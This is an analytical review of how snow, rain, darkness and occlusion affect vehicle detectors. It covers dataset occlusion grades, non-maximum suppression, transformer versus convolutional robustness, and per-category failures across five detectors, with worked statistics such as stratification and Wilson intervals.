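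The paper reports YOLOv12x's results by weather and by type of scene. Its "disaster" category contains ten videos in which heavy snow or haze badly degrades the picture.

| Videos | Number | Precision | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52 | 0.791 | 0.622 | 0.726 |
| Haze | 15 | 0.799 | 0.732 | 0.785 |
| Rain | 46 | 0.851 | 0.721 | 0.789 |
| Snow | 85 | 0.783 | 0.641 | 0.723 |
| "Disaster" | 10 | 0.765 | 0.559 | 0.656 |

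The detector scores only 0.003 lower on snow than on normal weather, but the two groups overlap. A video counts as snow only if flakes are visible, so a road with leftover snow under a clear sky counts as normal. The snow group also includes nine of the ten disaster videos. If mAP50 averaged evenly over videos, which it does only roughly, the detector would score about 0.731 on the other 76 snow videos, slightly higher than on normal weather. Ordinary snow seems to barely reduce accuracy for a detector trained on the same cameras in the same snowfall.

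Rain videos score 0.063 higher than normal-weather videos, which Huynh and colleagues attribute to the number of overlapping vehicles in the normal-weather videos. Overlap does make vehicles harder to find, but their other results do not support it as the main cause. Videos with heavy traffic score 0.769, compared with 0.726 for light traffic. Intersections, where cars queue at red lights, score 0.759, compared with 0.687 for open roads. Intersections make up about 54% of both the normal and the rain videos, but open roads make up 23% of the normal videos and 33% of the rain videos. This mix of scenes should have raised the normal-weather score relative to the rain score.

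Shadows may be part of the answer. Huynh and colleagues note that in sunshine the detectors draw one box around a vehicle and its shadow, and that cloud removes this problem, which would help in both rain and haze. Lyu and colleagues' camera-and-radar detector also did better under overcast skies (28.8) than clear ones (24.8), although those frames may come from different roads.

The mix of categories may matter more. mAP50 gives each category equal weight, and YOLOv12x's average precision ranges from 0.959 for cars to 0.317 for "unidentified". Leaving out "unidentified" would raise the overall score from 0.744 to 0.805, an increase almost exactly equal to the difference between normal weather and rain. A weather group without that category, or in which it happens to be easy to detect, could therefore score six points higher even if the detector finds cars no better. Testing this would require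 scores for each category in each kind of weather, which the paper does not give.

All the videos were recorded during the day, so the dataset cannot yet be used to measure the combined effect of snow and darkness. Huynh and colleagues plan to add night recordings.

### Why weather labels can mislead

Three other studies also found that snow had little effect or came with better scores. Each used a different sensor, and the explanations differ.

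In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) used only lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses to build a 3D cloud of points. They tested five detectors on WADS-3D, a winter dataset from Michigan's Upper Peninsula with 30,104 labelled cars, and CADC, a Canadian winter dataset with 7,000 frames. They used a filter to count the points that came from snowflakes in each frame, then sorted the frames from light to heavy snowfall into groups with similar numbers of cars.

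Yang and Bos found that car detection improved as snowfall got heavier. On WADS-3D, this held for all five detectors, even though they had trained only on clear-weather data. On CADC, the improvement was less steady. Removing the snowflakes from the test data raised average precision by 6.72% on WADS-3D and hardly at all on CADC, but detection still improved with heavier snowfall on both datasets. So on WADS-3D, the flakes lowered precision, but something else that came with heavier snowfall raised it by more.

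The most likely explanation is the number of laser points on each car. Across the groups, its correlation with snowfall was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. The distance to the cars showed no clear trend with snowfall on WADS-3D. Clean paint acts partly like a mirror, so a laser pulse that hits it at a steep angle bounces away from the sensor. Snow on the car scatters the pulse in all directions, including back to the sensor, and makes the car slightly bigger. Snowflakes close to the car may also add points.

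The evidence for the trend is weaker than the number of cars suggests. The reported significance levels imply only about 10 groups in WADS-3D and 15 in CADC, and frames from the same drive resemble each other. The comparison also covers only heavy and light snowfall, with no clear-weather drives as a reference. The benefit should not extend to cameras, because the layer of snow that returns more laser light hides the paint, badge and lights.

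Becker and colleagues used camera images from BDD100K and a small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, which they did not retrain on road scenes. For each condition, they plotted the detector's recall, precision and false alarms against the confidence threshold. They calculated how far these curves lay from the curves for clear daytime images. Two samples of the same condition differed by up to 0.44, so a distance of about that size could be due to chance.

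| Condition | Distance from clear daytime |
|---|---|
| Overcast, daytime | 0.41 |
| Snowy, daytime | 0.42 |
| Rainy, daytime | 0.50 |
| Snowy, night | 1.77 |
| Clear, night | 1.88 |
| Rainy, night | 2.36 |

Daytime snow changed the detector's behaviour no more than cloud did, whereas night changed it about four times as much. The detector's behaviour differed from that on clear days slightly less on snowy nights than on clear nights. Road type also mattered more than daytime snow, with a distance of 1.14 between city streets and highways by day. This is partly because vehicles appeared smaller on highways. In the resized test images, 81% of vehicles on daytime highways were less than 32 pixels tall, compared with 71% in cities.

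The method may miss some harm. It treats cars, trucks and buses as one category, so it would not register a detector mistaking snow-covered buses for trucks. The distance also does not show whether performance rose or fell. For vehicles at least 64 pixels tall, daytime snow reached a distance of 0.95, a little above the chance level of 0.82 for that size. Because BDD100K's "snowy" tag does not record severity, many mild images could mask the effect of a few severe ones.

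The sign-detection system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* combines a camera with lidar. It missed a smaller share of signs in heavy snow, light snow (0.36%) and heavy rain (0.44%) than in clear weather, but a larger share in fog (0.72%). It missed 0.17% at night and 0.67% by day. The miss rate varied most by road type, from 0.32% in urban areas to 1.16% on highways.

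The paper credits slower driving, and a simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a detector misses a sign in half of all frames and has 8 frames to find it. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign in all 8 is 0.39%. Suppose snow raises the miss rate per frame to 55%, but slower driving gives the detector 12 frames. The probability of missing the sign in all 12 is 0.08%, even though the detector does worse on each frame. Real misses are not independent, because a sign hidden in one frame is often hidden in the next, so the benefit would be smaller.

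The paper does not test this explanation, since it gives neither driving speeds nor the number of frames per sign. Road type could explain the result equally well if more of the 2,046 heavy-snow sequences came from cities. Signs also differ from most vehicles because their coating reflects light straight back to its source, which makes them bright in headlights and in lidar. On most vehicles, only the reflectors and number plates do this.

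### Comparing like with like

An invented example shows how traffic alone can reverse the apparent effect of snow. A camera films 1,000 vehicles in clear weather, most of them in queues, and 1,000 in snow, most of them on open road. The percentages are recall.

| | Open road | Queues | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% of 200 | 70% of 800 | 75% of 1,000 |
| Snow | 90% of 800 | 60% of 200 | 84% of 1,000 |

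Snow lowers recall by 5 points on the open road and by 10 points in queues. Yet overall recall is 9 points higher in snow (an example of Simpson's paradox) because 80% of the vehicles in snow are on the open road, where detection is easier.

Stratifying removes the effect of the traffic mix. It means dividing both sets of images into groups, or strata, that are alike in the confounder, scoring each stratum separately, and then averaging with the same weights for both conditions:

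adjusted score = sum over strata of (weight of the stratum × score in the stratum)

With the clear-weather mix of 20% open road and 80% queues, adjusted recall in snow is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60, or 66%, 9 points below the clear-weather figure of 75%. With the snow mix, adjusted recall in clear weather is 90%, 6 points above the 84% in snow. Recall is lower in snow with either mix, but the size of the loss depends on the traffic being described, so a study should state which weights it used.

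Matching pairs individual images or vehicles. For each snow image, the researcher picks a clear-weather image that is similar in relevant ways, such as camera, time of day, road type, number of vehicles and their size in pixels, and drops images without a match. ACDC's pairs match only partly because they show the same place but not the same traffic. A fixed roadside camera makes matching easier because the view and the road stay the same from summer to winter.

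Either method can correct only for recorded factors. BDD100K's tags allow a comparison of snowy and clear images on city streets by day, but not at equal driving speeds. Strata also shrink quickly as more factors are added. With 200 vehicles and a recall of 90%, the score can vary by about 4 points either way by chance. It can vary more if the vehicles come from only a few videos, because vehicles in one video share the same light, camera and snowfall. The number of separate videos or drives is therefore a better measure of the strength of the evidence than the number of frames. Average precision depends on how detections from all the images rank against each other, so its average over strata does not equal the score on the whole set. Recall at a fixed threshold does not have this problem.

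Snow itself causes some of the differences, and whether to adjust for them depends on the question. Yang and Bos describe the extra laser points as a confounder, but if snow on the cars produces them, they are part of the snow's effect. Adjusting for them would show how falling flakes affect lidar, while leaving them in shows how lidar performs on a snowy day. The same applies to slower driving, which gives the network extra frames of each sign. A company that wants to know whether its cars will miss signs this winter should leave the slower speeds in, though a car that keeps its summer speed in snow would lose any benefit from the extra frames. An engineer who wants to know whether the network can read a snowy image should compare single frames.

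### Where snow does harm

Snow does the most damage when it removes the contrast a network depends on. Huynh and colleagues observed that detectors often miss white vehicles in snowy scenes because the vehicles blend into the background. They don't report scores by vehicle colour, so the size of this loss is unknown.

Gamerdinger and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulated images of German rural roads, which have white posts at the edge. They trained detectors to find the posts and work out the position of the lane, then scored the share of lane points placed correctly in three dimensions. Two camera detectors trained on summer scenes, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, scored 0.58 in summer and 0.00 in snow, even when the snow cover was light. After training on snowy scenes, they scored 0.73 and 0.74 under the heaviest cover. The posts were therefore still detectable in snow, but the summer-trained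 detectors had learned to find them against a green background. PV-RCNN, a lidar detector that does not depend on colour, scored 0.74 under heavy snow with summer training alone.

Snow on the road also hides lane markings. Gamerdinger and colleagues simulated 20,000 summer frames and 60,000 winter ones with three levels of snow cover, and tested three networks that find lane markings in camera images. A predicted point counted as correct if it lay within 5 pixels of the true marking.

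| Training | Test road | SCNN | RESA | UFLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Summer | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Summer | Light snow, markings visible | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Summer | Full cover, markings hidden | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Snow | Full cover, markings hidden | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Markings under snow are not visible in the image, so SCNN and RESA must have learned to infer their position from the rest of the scene. UFLD did this after training only on summer data, which the researchers attribute to the fixed layout of the roads, all of which have two lanes of standard width. Real roads vary more, and snowploughs and tyre tracks shift the lane that drivers use, so the recovery is likely to be smaller outside the simulator.

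The researchers also added falling flakes to the images, which separates the effect of snowfall from that of snow cover. On fully covered roads, flakes changed the lane-marking networks' scores by no more than 0.01, whether the networks had trained on summer or snowy scenes. The researchers conclude that snowfall has no significant effect on either approach, but their results for roadside posts contradict this. Under the heaviest snow cover, adding flakes lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 0.73 to 0.09 and YOLOv5's from 0.74 to 0.12, even though both had trained with snow. The posts are thin, so a few flakes can hide one or look like one. The two lidar detectors' scores changed by no more than 0.04.

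Extreme snowfall makes a detector miss more vehicles even when it has trained on such conditions. In the disaster videos from Suwon, YOLOv12x's recall was 0.559, compared with 0.622 in normal weather, while its precision fell only from 0.791 to 0.765. Huynh and colleagues describe distant vehicles in these videos as grey shapes without features, which the detectors often take for background even though they could label them "unidentified". They warn that traffic managers relying on such a detector may see an empty road during a snowstorm when the road is full of slow or stranded vehicles.

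## What happens when other vehicles block part of the view?

A truck in the next lane hides one large part of a vehicle and shows its own wheels, windows and lights there instead, whereas falling snow hides small patches all over the vehicle. The number of errors depends on how much of the vehicle is hidden, which part is hidden and what covers it, but most datasets record only how much is hidden.

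### How datasets grade occlusion

Grades usually start from the share of an object's area that is out of sight:

occlusion = 1 − visible area / full area

Annotators can outline the visible area, but they have to guess the full area. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) describes how several pedestrian datasets do this. For Caltech Pedestrian, annotators drew one box around the visible part and another around their estimate of the whole person. In CityPersons, the box for the whole person has a fixed width of 0.41 times its height. Vehicles have no such standard shape. When 5 metres of a truck stick out from behind a bus, 38% of the truck is hidden if it is 8 metres long and 58% if it is 12.

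The datasets then cut the percentages into grades at different points. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) puts its boundaries at 10%, 40% and 80% hidden. nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, grades by the share that is visible instead, in the four bins that *AmodalBox* (2026) uses to break down its scores. An object that is 38% hidden gets these grades:

| Dataset | Grades | Grade at 38% hidden |
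|---|---|---|
| Caltech Pedestrian | Partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | Heavy |
| CityPersons | "Reasonable" up to 35%, heavy 35–75% | Heavy |
| EuroCity Persons | Low 10–40%, moderate 40–80%, strong over 80% | Low |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | Partial up to 50%, heavy over 50% | Partial |
| nuScenes | 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100% visible | 60–80% visible |

KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset, labels how hidden each car is with ordered levels from "fully visible" to "largely occluded", but it doesn't define them by percentages, as *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) points out. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) imitated KITTI's codes 0 to 3 for cars in other datasets. It calculated how much of each car's box is covered by nearer boxes and divided the range into four equal parts. A car that is 20% hidden therefore gets code 0, KITTI's code for "fully visible", while one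 that is 80% hidden gets code 3, which KITTI uses for an unknown level, according to *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (2024).

Scores can differ between datasets that use the same occlusion limit, because one may have more fully visible objects. Researchers often report results for people who are at most 35% hidden, but *CityPersons* (2017) found that over 60% of Caltech's pedestrians are fully visible, compared with under 30% in its own dataset. In the lowest visibility bin of nuScenes, *ePose* (2021) found many labelled objects that the cameras cannot see at all, partly because the lidar is mounted higher on the car and can detect objects over obstacles. A camera-based detector could find these objects only by guessing.

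Broad grades also make it hard to see where detection starts to fail. Gilroy and colleagues tested seven detectors on 820 people, grouped by how much of each person was hidden, in steps of ten percentage points from fully visible to 99% hidden. The share of people found began to fall markedly at about 50% hidden for most detectors and at about 30% for RetinaNet. A "heavy" grade that starts at 35% therefore mixes people most of these detectors still find with people they miss.

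### How a blocking vehicle causes errors

A small occlusion can hide the one part that identifies a vehicle. The badge, which Lima and colleagues' network needed to name the make, covers perhaps 1% of a car's front. If a post hides the badge, the car is still almost fully visible by any of the grades above, but its make may be impossible to identify. A truck with its whole cab hidden, however, is still recognizable as a truck if the cargo bed shows. Silva and colleagues' "unsuitable" category accounts for this because it is based on whether the key parts are visible, and some datasets have a label for vehicles too occluded to identify.

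The blocking vehicle also adds its own features. If a car stands in front of a bus, a picture cropped around the bus contains a complete set of car headlights and wheels, and a classifier that must give one label may label it "car". Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, separated this kind of distraction from the loss of detail. They trained a transformer to recognise 196 types of car, then covered up to 90% of each test picture with either plain grey or cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. Foliage and rubble lowered accuracy much more than grey did, even though they covered the same amount of the picture. Maps of the network's attention showed that this was because it stayed on the visible parts of the car under grey masks, but often moved to the foliage or rubble.

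A car in front of a bus, unlike leaves or rubble, belongs to one of the categories the network can choose. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to that case in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*. They replaced squares of one ImageNet photograph with squares from another, which usually showed something from a different category. The accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, fell much faster than that of Swin, a transformer of the same size.

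Detection systems can report two or three overlapping vehicles as one. Simple traffic counters that look for moving pixels make this error because vehicles that touch in the image form a single moving shape. *Data collection from highways* (2026) reports that its counter of this type counted every vehicle correctly in two short clips but was only 83% to 86% accurate on two long recordings, mostly because it merged vehicles. Neural detectors can also draw one box around two vehicles, or find both and then delete one of the boxes.

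### How detectors delete overlapping boxes

Most detectors propose several boxes for each vehicle. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates:

1. Keep the box with the highest confidence.
2. Delete every other box whose intersection over union with it reaches a set threshold.
3. Repeat with the boxes that remain.

Suppose one car partly hides a second, which partly hides a third, and the correct box for each covers the whole car, including any hidden part. All boxes are 200 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and they sit level with one another in the image. The detector has also proposed a duplicate box for the nearest car.

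| Box | Horizontal position | Confidence | Overlap with nearest car's box | Result at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest car | 0–200 | 0.92 | – | Kept |
| Duplicate | 10–210 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Deleted |
| Middle car | 60–260 | 0.81 | 0.54 | Deleted |
| Farthest car | 120–320 | 0.70 | 0.25 | Kept |

The boxes of the nearest and middle cars share 140 × 100 pixels and together cover 260 × 100, so their overlap is 140/260, or 0.54. The detector found all three cars but reports only two because it discards the middle car's box. A threshold of 0.6 would keep that box, but it would also keep any duplicate box that overlaps by less than 0.6, which would then count as a false alarm.

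In *Visibility Guided NMS* (2020), Gählert, Franke and colleagues calculated how many vehicles this step would delete even if the detector's boxes were perfect. They give 0.3 to 0.5 as the usual range of thresholds. The highest possible recall for vehicles was 95.6% on KITTI, which has 2.9 vehicles per image, and 86.9% on Synscapes, a computer-generated dataset of city streets with 7.1 vehicles per image. On crowded streets, a detector could therefore lose about one vehicle in eight even if it recognized every vehicle correctly. Real losses also depend on the detector and the viewpoint. In the Suwon videos, detection scores were even higher in heavy traffic than in light traffic.

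Boxes that cover only the visible parts of vehicles overlap less. In the example above, the middle car's visible part runs from 200 to 260 and does not overlap the nearest car at all. Gählert and colleagues trained a detector to predict both full and visible-part boxes, used the visible-part boxes to decide which detections to delete, and reported the full boxes for the rest. Average precision for cars and vans rose from 84.0 to 88.3 on Synscapes, but only from 80.3 to 80.7 on KITTI. A better-known alternative, Soft-NMS, lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) recommends it for vehicles that are close together, but in Gählert and colleagues' tests it changed the overall score by no more than 0.3 points on any dataset.

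Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object, so they can skip suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) offers both options, and the version with suppression is usually slightly more accurate. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) notes that skipping suppression does not resolve severe occlusion, because predictions for crowded objects still compete with each other during training. The transformer-based RT-DETR is designed to work without suppression, but *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) found that it sometimes gave one vehicle several boxes with different labels, and added a suppression step to remove them.

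### Grey masks over military vehicles

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, compared scattered and solid occlusion on 18 types of tank, troop carrier, artillery and other military vehicle, with about 50 images of each. CLIP is a family of models trained to match pictures with their captions. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the name of each category.

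The researchers covered the images with grey in steps of 5%, from nothing to everything, in five patterns. "Snow" consists of spots one to three pixels wide and "rain" of thin vertical streaks. "Grid" blanks out random cells of a 10-by-10 grid, "bars" places six vertical bars across the picture, and "slide" moves a solid edge from left to right. They summarised each series of accuracies by the normalised area under the curve (NAUC):

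NAUC = average accuracy over all levels of occlusion / accuracy without occlusion

The average is calculated from the area under the accuracy curve. A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to zero scores 50%. No real model can score 100%, because the last image is entirely grey and the model can only guess.

PE-Core-ViT-L/14, one of the stronger models, averaged 61.3% accuracy on the snow and rain patterns and 78.9% on the other three. With 80% of the image covered, its accuracy fell by 60.2 points under rain but only 21.6 under bars. The paper's methods description lists the grid as a scattered pattern, like snow and rain, but the 78.9% average includes it with the solid patterns. Moving the grid to the scattered group would change the averages to 66.4% and 80.0% and shrink the difference from about 18 points to about 14.

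The size of the patches explains much of this difference. The model cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide. A solid edge covering half the image leaves about half the patches intact, but spots three pixels wide covering the same area damage almost every patch.

The study also compared two of the original CLIP models, an enlarged ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Both identified 34.8% of the uncovered images. The table gives their NAUC in per cent:

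| Pattern | ResNet-50x4 | ViT-B/16 | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 32.6 | 54.7 | 22.1 |
| Snow | 38.2 | 60.0 | 21.8 |
| Grid | 48.9 | 64.5 | 15.6 |
| Bars | 50.0 | 54.5 | 4.5 |
| Slide | 72.2 | 74.8 | 2.6 |

The transformer's 22-point lead is on images with snow and rain. Its lead is less than 5 points on bars and the sliding edge, which most resemble a vehicle blocking the view. Each result comes from a single run on a small test set.

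NAUC can also make a better model look worse, because it measures the share of its accuracy on uncovered images that a model keeps when vehicles are partly covered. Fine-tuning every layer of another CLIP model lowered its average NAUC from 65.1% to 62.9%. But its accuracy on uncovered images rose from 55.6% to 93.3%, so its average accuracy over all patterns and levels rose from about 36% to 59%. The fine-tuned model is therefore the better choice for identifying partly hidden vehicles.

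Grey masks leave out many of the effects of a real vehicle blocking the view. They have no wheels or headlights to suggest another category, and they lack texture, which Gijzen and colleagues found adds errors on its own. Their size is also set as a percentage of the image rather than of the vehicle, so a 30% mask might hide only background or most of a distant tank. In traffic, the hidden area is more predictable because a nearer car usually covers the lower part of the one behind, including the wheels and number plate. The vehicle behind also appears smaller because it is farther away.

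### Real occlusion and a comparison with people

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), a benchmark built from real occlusions. It contains about 88,000 pictures cropped from videos, in 23 categories, and grades them as not occluded, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. Nearly all the categories are animals. The researchers removed vehicles because too few were fully visible, so the results apply to traffic only by analogy.

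The researchers fine-tuned each network on unoccluded pictures only. Twenty people then labelled pictures from a subset of 552 that excluded small and blurred images. The researchers dropped the two who did worst. The best network was Swin, trained with blended pairs of images.

| Grade | People | Best Swin | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not occluded | 94.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% |
| Up to half hidden | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.6% |
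| More than half hidden | 80.0% | 77.2% | 58.7% |

Swin scores within three points of people at every grade. With only 184 pictures per grade, a difference that small could be due to chance.

Much of the apparent loss from occlusion had other causes. On the full test set, the same Swin model scored 89.4% on unoccluded images and 59.7% on images where more than half of the object was hidden, a loss of about 30 points. On the subset without small and blurred images, the loss was about 17 points. That subset also has equal numbers of images from each category, which may explain part of the difference.

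Kassaw and colleagues also covered unoccluded pictures with artificial occluders and concluded that these rank networks in much the same order as real ones. The order is similar, with one large exception: the plain transformer ViT-B fell from eighth place to last of 14. But artificial occluders greatly exaggerate the distance between networks, as the accuracies on the full test set show:

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Swin | Swin's lead |
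|---|---|---|---|
| Not occluded | 79.3% | 89.1% | 9.8 |
| Up to half hidden, real | 65.1% | 75.1% | 10.0 |
| Up to half hidden, pasted objects | 58.7% | 85.5% | 26.8 |
| More than half hidden, real | 46.8% | 59.4% | 12.6 |
| More than half hidden, pasted objects | 41.3% | 69.8% | 28.5 |

Swin's lead is only slightly larger with real occlusion than without occlusion, so most of its advantage comes from recognising these objects better in general.

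People kept a clear advantage when the occluder was finely divided, like a fence or leaves. At the highest level of occlusion, Swin trailed people by about 9 more points with grids and lines than with solid boxes. Van Woerden and colleagues' later results on snow and rain agree with this and extend it to vehicles. Gijzen and colleagues add that texture matters as well as shape. Both later studies used artificial occluders and no human participants, so they do not test how close networks come to people on real occlusions.

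### Architecture or training?

The claim that transformers resist occlusion goes back to *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), which deleted random squares from ImageNet photographs and found that DeiT, a transformer, lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50. The squares lay on the same 14-by-14 grid that the transformer uses for its patches, so each patch was either whole or blank. ResNet-50 was also an older design. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) repeated the test with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and its accuracy did not drop as sharply as that of the older ones. When less than half the image was missing, ConvNeXt was only slightly less robust than Swin, a transformer.

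Lee and colleagues compared the same two designs in a "tiny" (T) and a "small" (S) version. Within each version, the two networks are matched in size and perform almost equally well on ordinary photographs. The first two rows count only the network's top answer, and the last two count any of its top five.

| Occluder | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
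| Objects pasted onto photographs | 47.6 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| Objects in a simulated scene | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Real blocks and cardboard | 40.4 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |

The paper's results support its conclusion that transformers handle occlusion better ("a resounding yes") for pasted objects, where Swin, a transformer, leads by 9 to 11 points. In simulated scenes, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, did better at both sizes. Each design did better once in photographs with real occlusion, but these show only about 40 household objects, so the differences may be due to chance.

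Training can change how well a model handles occlusion, even when its architecture stays the same. When Lee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on photographs with squares from other photographs mixed in, it matched Swin on the test that uses such squares. On pasted objects it gained only about one point, closing little of the gap there. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that training with parts of the image removed made both a transformer and ResNet-50 considerably more robust to missing patches. In IRUO, the transformer ViT-B identified 47.7% of objects that were more than half hidden, barely more than ResNet-50. DeiT, which has nearly the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe, identified 57.4%.

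The effect of occlusion also depends on the mix of training images. *Synscapes* (2018) tested a network trained on busy German streets and found that it outlined cars and buses most accurately when they were partly hidden. The paper suggests this is likely because fully visible vehicles were rare in the training images.

Using a transformer probably helps when the occluder is scattered or comes from an unrelated picture, because the network can give less weight to patches that do not fit the others. The evidence that it helps when one solid object blocks another is weak. A team choosing a network for traffic images would learn more from its accuracy on real occluded vehicles than from whether it is a transformer.

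### A stop sign behind a parked ambulance

Occlusion can also delay a correct answer. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors processed its camera images. The researchers averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, and required an average of 0.75 before the car reached its stopping distance:

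stopping distance = speed × reaction time / 3.6 + speed² / (250 × friction)

The formula takes speed in kilometres per hour and reaction time in seconds, and gives the stopping distance in metres. On dry asphalt, with a reaction time of about one second, the stopping distance is 25.55 metres. In clear weather with the sign in full view, the detectors' confidence passed 0.75 well before the car was that close to the sign. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, their average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. At the speed used here, that delays detection by about 0.9 seconds, and by the same formula the car would stop 12 metres beyond the sign.

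Adding rain or darkness to the ambulance scene moved the point of recognition only one to three metres closer to the sign, so the ambulance accounts for most of the delay. In one run on a rainy night, however, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and then rose again.

The study describes the occlusion only as "moderate" and doesn't state how much of the sign was visible at each distance. Some of the delay may be unavoidable, because nobody could read the sign until the car had moved far enough that the ambulance no longer blocked it. The average is also a strict measure, because if one detector finds nothing, the other four must average 0.94 to reach the threshold. The best single detector may therefore have recognised the sign earlier.

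Two drives with a real car, in which a person stood in front of the sign, gave similar results. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors' average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and passed 0.75 at about 13 metres. At 10 miles per hour, they recognised the sign from 28 metres away, but at about 10 metres their average confidence briefly dropped from 0.85 to 0.15. Software that acts on each frame separately could have stopped braking during that drop.

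## Are the same categories hard for different architectures?

A city whose detector misses buses might replace it with one of a different design, or run both. Either step helps only if the two detectors miss different vehicles. The most direct evidence on this comes from Mahin and colleagues, who tested five detectors in the same four adverse conditions and scored each category separately.

### Five detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

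The five detectors were three YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and DETR. A YOLO model predicts boxes and labels in a single pass, whereas Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each one. DETR uses a transformer. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector once, for 100 passes through 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, and tested it on ACDC without further training. The table gives the relative drop in mAP50 in per cent.

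| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 |

All five models lost the most at night, between 50% and 63%. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, but YOLO11m still outscored it in every condition because it had a higher clear-weather score to begin with.

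The drops by category, again in per cent, look much more alike than the designs do:

| Detector | Snow: bus | Snow: truck | Snow: person | Snow: car | Night: bus | Night: truck | Night: person | Night: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 56.7 | 40.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 41.5 | 27.6 |
| YOLOv8m | 55.3 | 36.0 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 87.3 | 35.2 | 22.4 |
| YOLO11m | 58.2 | 38.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 91.0 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
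| Faster R-CNN | 45.0 | 23.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 72.7 | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| DETR | 65.6 | 34.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 49.1 | 34.4 |

In snow, every detector's performance dropped most on buses, followed by trucks, people and cars. At night, buses and trucks were the two worst categories for every detector, though their order varied.

The pattern is less regular in rain and fog. In rain, all five detectors lost the most on buses (51% to 68%), but only YOLOv8n and DETR lost more on trucks than on people, and Faster R-CNN lost less on trucks than on cars. In fog, no detector lost anything on buses. The paper calls buses the category most sensitive to the environment, which fits the results for rain, snow and darkness but not for fog.

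### Testing the agreement

The five detectors' agreement in snow does not amount to five separate findings, because the detectors are not independent. They learned from the same images, and three of them are close relatives. Even DETR, in its standard form, passes the image through a convolutional ResNet before the transformer. The detectors were also tested on the same vehicles, so if the few buses in the snow images happen to be distant or cut off by the edge of the frame, all five scores for buses fall together. Five detectors ranking four categories at random would all produce the same order about once in 330,000 tries, but that calculation assumes independence, so it overstates the strength of the evidence here.

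Rarity in the test images lowers average precision but not recall, so recall provides a further check. Compared with clear weather, snow lowered recall by 27% to 41% for buses, 15% to 33% for trucks and 4% to 14% for people, and raised it slightly for cars. All five detectors had the same order on this measure too. YOLO11m found about 23 of the 68 buses in snow, or 34%, compared with 57% in clear weather. Chance could move the snow figure to anywhere between about 24% and 46%, which is still below 57%, so it is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

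The night results for trucks are much weaker, because the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. All three YOLO models had a truck recall of 22.7%, which is 5 trucks out of 22. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, shows how uncertain that is:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of trucks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 5/22 and n = 22, the interval is about 10% to 43%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 5% to 40%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some methods produce intervals that are narrow but inaccurate. The choice of formula matters most for samples this small. Both formulas understate the uncertainty if the same truck appears in several frames.

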